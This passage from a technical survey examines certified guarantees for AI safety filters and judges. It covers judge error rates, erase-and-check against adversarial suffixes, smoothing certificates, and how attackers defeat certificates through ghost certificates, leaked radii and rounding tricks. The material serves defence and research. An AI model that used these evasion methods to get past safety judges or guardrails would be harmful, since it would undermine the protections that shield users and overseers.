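Both results assume that the judge misses harmful answers exactly as often as it wrongly flags harmless ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allows the two error rates to differ. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of the bad answers and rejects 10% of the good ones. If "good" means harmless, the share of answers judged harmless is q = 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the true harmless share. When 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge labels 54% of all answers harmless, so q is above one half even though most answers are harmful and both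 error rates are below one half. This judge overstates the harmless share whenever the true share is below 75%.

The correction also needs the exact error rate, and an upper limit won't do. If a judge makes no errors at all and calls 80% of the answers harmless, then p is 80%, but a user who cautiously sets e to 10% would claim 87.5%. A sound alternative uses only an upper limit a on the share of harmful answers that the judge misses:

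p ≥ (q − a)/(1 − a)

For q = 80% and a = 10%, this gives 77.8% and a radius of 0.38.

It is difficult to find a value of a that holds for the answers to this particular prompt. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. If a rose by that much, from 5% to 29%, the radius at q = 80% would fall from 0.40 to 0.29. When an attacker altered the answers to deceive the judges, some judges missed every harmful answer, and in that case no value of q certifies anything.

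*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. These were hard cases because another judge had already called every answer harmful, while people rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This is good evidence that an error rate from a standard benchmark may not hold under attack, though it doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers.

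Researchers can measure the two error rates directly using human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' settings, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Their correction still works if the proportion of good answers changes, but not if the judge's error rates change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the labelled answers and those being tested.

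### Guarantees for the average prompt

Some recent certificates limit the average error or risk over many prompts. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, prove upper limits on a judge's error rate. They take an existing safety judge and fine-tune so few parameters that the change can be described in as little as 80 bits. This leaves little room to fit chance patterns in the training examples, so the judge's error on those examples is close to its true error. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled answers, the limits for five judges were between 16.9% and 22.6% with 95% confidence, while ordinary fine-tuning gave no useful limit.

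This error rate doesn't give the value of *a* for a single prompt, because it is an average over all prompts and both kinds of error. If 15% of the answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer harmless has an error rate of only 15%. The guarantee also stops holding if the generator, its settings or the mix of prompts changes.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify the generated answers themselves in this average sense. A guard model scores the risk of each claim as the generator writes it, and the system goes back and rewrites claims that score too high. Kang and colleagues then average the guard's risk scores over a set of calibration prompts and add a margin for sampling error. For example, if the average score on 500 prompts is 5%, the average for new prompts from the same source is at most about 8%, with 95% confidence. Their proof limits only this average, although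 they word the theorem as a limit on the risk of each prompt. One prompt in 20 could therefore produce a harmful answer every time without exceeding the proven limit.

The system had lower risk scores than five alternatives on harmful requests with suffixes optimised by the GCG attack. With caching, it took less than five seconds per prompt, while generating ten answers and picking the safest took more than 40. However, the guard's own score defines the risk, so a harmful answer that the guard fails to detect counts as safe. A new kind of attack would also produce prompts unlike those in the calibration set. The certificate doesn't give a distance within which a prompt can safely change.

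### Checking shortened prompts

Filtering the prompt before the model answers allows a much simpler proof. *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The system runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the system also rejects it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens.

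With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of harmful prompts against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and the system accepted 94% of safe prompts. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, which is a smaller model, raised these figures to 100% and 98%. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts without any suffix, so it doesn't depend on the maximum suffix length. Certifying against longer suffixes does increase false alarms, because it requires more checks and a safe prompt has to pass all of them. If each of 21 checks had an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject about 6% of safe prompts.

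The number of checks also depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 inserted tokens:

| Position of the inserted tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 20% of the versions. This caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes but no longer guarantees detection.

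The method guarantees that an attacker can't make a recognised harmful prompt look safe by adding tokens, but added tokens can still make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues accept this because users have little reason to get their own requests rejected. Since one flagged version is enough to reject a prompt, the method needs no majority vote and gives stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing in their comparison. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording or harmful prompts that the filter misses even without added tokens.

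Chen and colleagues' detectors, with their very low flagging threshold, pursue the same one-directional goal with random noise. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extend it to prompts that combine text and an image. Separate certificates for the two parts aren't enough, because each assumes that the other part stays fixed. Suppose the noise masks each token with a probability of 90% and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and that the filter flags 80% of the noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues' formula then gives these guarantees:

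| Attack | Guaranteed share of copies flagged |
|---|---|
| Replace one token | 70.0% |
| Change the image by 0.35 | 55.6% |
| Both | 47.3% |

A filter that requires a majority is safe against either change alone, but both together could defeat it. To find the worst case, the joint certificate ranks every combination of noisy text and noisy image by how much more likely the attack makes it.

Related certificates cover other parts of a system built around a language model. *SMSR* (2026) adapts the masking argument to agents that retrieve notes from memory, when an attacker controls a limited number of the entries. *GenOS* (2026) bounds how much the meaning of AI-written code can change when a developer replaces a prompt, model or tool. The bound is the sum of separate limits for each step of the process, and those limits may be statistical estimates.

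### Random changes instead of attacks

Users also change prompts by accident, through typos or a different layout. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify that most such changes leave the answer correct. They compare the model's margin on the original prompt with how far random changes typically lower it. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, for any distribution, at most 10% of outcomes lie more than 3.16 standard deviations from the average. If random changes lower a margin by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, then at least 90% of them lower it by at most 0.5 + 3.16 × 0.6, or about 2.4, so a margin of 3 is enough.

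The average drop matters because random changes often push a logit in a consistent direction. Zhou and colleagues fit a linear formula to predict this push and subtract the prediction from the logit. They tested three models on classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. The table shows the average share of examples certified with an allowed failure rate of 10%.

| Model | Changes | Before the correction | After the correction |
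|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | layout | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | layout | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | layout | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | typos and markup | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | typos and markup | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | typos and markup | 32.4% | 63.8% |

In tests, the models correctly answered almost all altered versions of the certified prompts. The correction usually lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts, by 1% to 16% on average depending on the model and the type of change.

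This guarantee is much weaker than a certified radius. If one typo in 200 flips the answer, the certificate is still valid, and an attacker only has to find that typo. The certificate also depends on the mix of changes staying the same, so one for layout changes doesn't cover misspellings.

Longer answers would need far larger margins. We could keep the total failure rate for a 100-token reply at 10% by allowing each token a failure rate of 0.1%. Chebyshev's inequality then requires a margin that covers 31.6 standard deviations instead of 3.16. In the example above, the margin would have to be about 19.5 at every token, so the top token would have to be about 300 million times as probable as any other. Zhou and colleagues' preliminary tests on generated answers and summaries measure how much accuracy the correction restores, but don't certify the text.

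## What does a valid certificate leave unprotected?

A sound, correctly calculated certificate can still leave a system open to attack. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same under a stated set of changes to the input. The answer may already be wrong, or an attacker may make a larger change than the certificate covers. The proof may also describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds its results.

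### Wrong answers with large radii

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always assigns 75% of the votes to the same class. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies a radius of 0.34 for every input. The radius is sound because no change to the input can alter the label, but the labels are useless.

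Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so calculating it requires labelled data. A system in use has no correct label to check against, and an attacker may have altered the input before the system receives it. The radius then helps only if we know how far the attacker could have moved the input. If the attacker could have moved an image by at most 0.3 and the received image has a radius of 0.5, the original image lies inside that radius and gets the same label, so the attack didn't change the label. If the attacker could have moved the image by 4, the original may lie outside the radius and get a different label.

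Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, show that attackers can exploit this. They took ImageNet photographs that smoothed classifiers had labelled correctly and certified, 100 for each model and noise level. They then altered each photograph by an l2 distance between 2 and 10, aiming for a wrong label with a large radius. In one example, the original had a radius of 0.40 and the altered image, at a distance of 4, had a radius of 1.23. Both certificates are valid, because the change was ten times the first radius and the wrong label is stable around the altered image.

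A vote by three networks at σ = 0.25 gave a wrong label to nearly 100% of the altered images, compared with about 40% of those from an earlier attack. In a harder test, the attack had to produce one particular wrong label and a certificate for it. It succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with just over 20% for the earlier attack. Vo and colleagues also fooled DensePure, a defence that removes noise from images before classifying them, in 30% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the change. These attacks assume full access to the model.

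An attacker can also stop a smoothed classifier from answering. When Vo and colleagues tried to make a single network output a particular wrong label with changes of size 2, the network abstained on 84% of the images at σ = 0.5. Near a decision boundary, a finite sample of votes often can't establish a winner.

### What an attacker learns from a radius

Publishing a certified radius can make an attack easier. An attacker who knows the radius can skip smaller changes, which will fail, and concentrate on larger ones. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu et al., 2024) compared an attack that uses this information with standard attacks on smoothed classifiers. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5 against PGD, the strongest of the standard attacks.

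| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median size of successful changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | using radii | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 seconds |
| ImageNet | using radii | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 seconds |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 seconds |

On CIFAR-10, the changes were about 10% smaller at almost the same success rate. The larger difference on ImageNet is harder to interpret, because each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, and PGD succeeded on more images. The successful changes on CIFAR-10 were typically 56% larger than the certified radius. These results don't break the certificates, but smaller changes are harder for people to notice.

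Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted label. Withholding the radius while publishing the vote shares doesn't help, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them, and even a rough estimate of σ gave the attack an advantage. Secrecy makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, since an attacker can train a substitute model on the system's answers. It doesn't protect against someone who has the model and can calculate the radii directly. In their later paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues suggest giving certificates only to trusted users.

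Customers and regulators may nevertheless want to check a company's robustness claims. The company can prove such a claim without revealing the model's weights by using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. The input and the radius usually remain public, so the proof doesn't solve the problem of leaked radii. These proofs also rely on coarsely rounded numbers, which makes the problem of rounding error worse.

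### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most robustness proofs assume that a network computes on real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Zero-knowledge systems typically use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point. In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) warn that rounding can make a certificate unsound even if its proof is correct for real numbers, and that fixed-point arithmetic increases the risk.

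Suppose a margin starts at 0.30 and each of 100 neurons can lower it by up to 0.004. The total reduction can reach 0.40, so the label isn't safe. A system that rounds to the nearest hundredth turns every 0.004 into 0.00 and certifies the label anyway. Sound interval operations round lower limits down and upper limits up, so each reduction lies between 0.00 and 0.01 and the total lies between 0 and 1. This range is wide, but it contains the true value, and because it extends past 0.30, the system correctly doesn't certify the label.

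PANDA, a system that Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certified but Private*, can prove claims about networks with 2.9 million parameters in about five minutes, but its proofs cover only the rounded calculation. When Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of rounding, PANDA confirmed every claim that the ordinary calculation had certified. However, they tested only inputs that had passed the ordinary calculation, so the experiment couldn't reveal inputs that PANDA certifies wrongly. They suggest closing this gap by adapting the interval analysis in Azkaban, a competing system published in September 2026. Azkaban provides sound interval operations for zero-knowledge proofs, including dot products and division, and supports both fully connected and convolutional networks.

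Sound intervals around the exact outputs may still not contain the deployed network's computed outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with simple sums. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, while double precision gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format, and parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but misbehave in a chosen computing environment. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

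The risk is much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from a certifier that uses exact arithmetic, on three ordinary image classifiers that run in 32-bit floating point. False certificates appeared only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images with 256 brightness levels found none.

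Murray then added huge constants to the networks. These constants cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating point. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

To fix this, Murray requires a larger margin, which must exceed the Lipschitz constant times the radius, plus a bound on the rounding error at every input within that radius. The next table shows how much this lowers certified accuracy, at a radius of 0.141 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other datasets. The EMNIST datasets contain handwritten letters and digits.

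| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified, ignoring rounding in the network | Certified, including rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% |
| EMNIST Balanced | 47 | 83.59% | 71.25% | 68.33% |
| EMNIST ByClass | 62 | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% |

CIFAR-10 images have a much greater l2 length relative to the certified radius, so the rounding error is larger compared with the change under test. The number of classes doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10, since the 62-class network has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point. Measuring the rounding error with a higher-precision run of the network raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

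The method certified nothing in float16. Its error bound becomes useless once a layer has 2,048 inputs. Language models usually run in 16-bit or smaller formats and often have wider layers, so they would need a different bound.

Even a careful check of the arithmetic relies on some unproven assumptions. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) re-verified its certificates with a separate evaluator, but it only tested the evaluator's code and measured the accuracy of the mathematical library, without proving either.

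### Certified changes and realistic changes

A correctly computed certificate may still cover only changes much smaller than an attacker would make. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) studies a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. The attacks add sound that people can't hear because the user's speech masks it. At a budget of 0 dB, the added sound is allowed to reach the threshold of audibility at every frequency.

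The attacks had budgets between −20 and 0 dB, while the certificate covers perturbations only up to about −26 dB. Decibels are logarithmic, so the certified amplitude is about half that of the weakest attack and a twentieth that of the strongest. Shamsaie and Modarressi call the certificate a guaranteed floor and say it gives no guarantee against the strong attacks.

The defence works much better in practice than the certificate suggests. At 0 dB, attackers forced a chosen response in 91.7% of trials against the undefended assistant and 8.3% against the defended one. However, the defended assistant uses noise only during training and has no certificate. The certificate applies to a slower version that takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies, which certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5 in the model's internal representation of the sound.

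With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above 0.616. Using 100,000 copies would raise this limit to about 0.95. If the input budget grew in proportion to the limit, it would reach about −22 dB, which is still below the weakest attack.

Some changes that look harmless are large by the usual measures of distance. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has a vertical edge between black and white running from top to bottom. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 672 values from 0 to 1, an l2 distance of about 26. Typical ImageNet certificates cover distances of 3 or less. A certificate for such shifts has to define the allowed changes by how far the picture moves, just as an edit radius defines them by the number of edits.

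### Why larger radii cost accuracy

For a fixed model, certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, because every image certified at 1.0 is also certified at 0.5. A model built to certify larger radii is usually less accurate on unaltered images. More smoothing noise hides details that distinguish the classes, and a smaller Lipschitz constant prevents the scores from changing quickly between similar images with different labels.

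The data can also limit how robust any accurate classifier can be. If two images with different correct labels are 1.0 apart, the point halfway between them is 0.5 from each. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it can't be correct on both images and robust to changes of size 0.5 around each.

Lin and colleagues list results for standard smoothing methods on CIFAR-10. The radii are l1 distances, and the networks had trained on noisy images.

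| Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 60.4% | 38.8% | 24.1% | 16.3% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Uniform | 69.8% | 59.4% | 50.3% | 43.7% | 31.9% | 29.2% |

Uniform noise gives higher certified accuracy at every radius, but its accuracy still falls by more than half between radii of 0.5 and 3.0. Without training on noisy images, its certified accuracy was about 10% even at a radius of 0.5, no better than guessing among ten classes.

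### No finite set of guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from producing prohibited content. A journal had published the proof in May.

This result doesn't conflict with certificates. NIST claims that for any guardrails, at least one prompt gets past them, but that prompt can lie outside the set that a certificate covers. For example, erase-and-check covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens after a harmful request that its filter recognises. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁴ prompts for a single request. A rewording of the request that the filter doesn't recognise could still defeat the system.

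The formal theorem is also narrower than the announcement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given set of rules. The unprovable statement is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n. If a checker could confirm this for a large n, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, then output that prompt. That program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the confirmed statement.

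This shows that a checker can't prove every truth about prompts, but it doesn't show that a harmful prompt will get past a filter. A filter that rejects everything would be useless, but no prompt could get past it. The practical warning depends more on Vassilev's other argument, that people can disguise a harmful request in endless ambiguous ways. Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for systems that limit prompt length, where the number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to test one by one. But a certificate can cover a huge set without testing each member, as erase-and-check does.

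NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A certified radius applies only to the model it was calculated for, so anyone who relies on certificates must recalculate the radius each time an update changes the model's weights.
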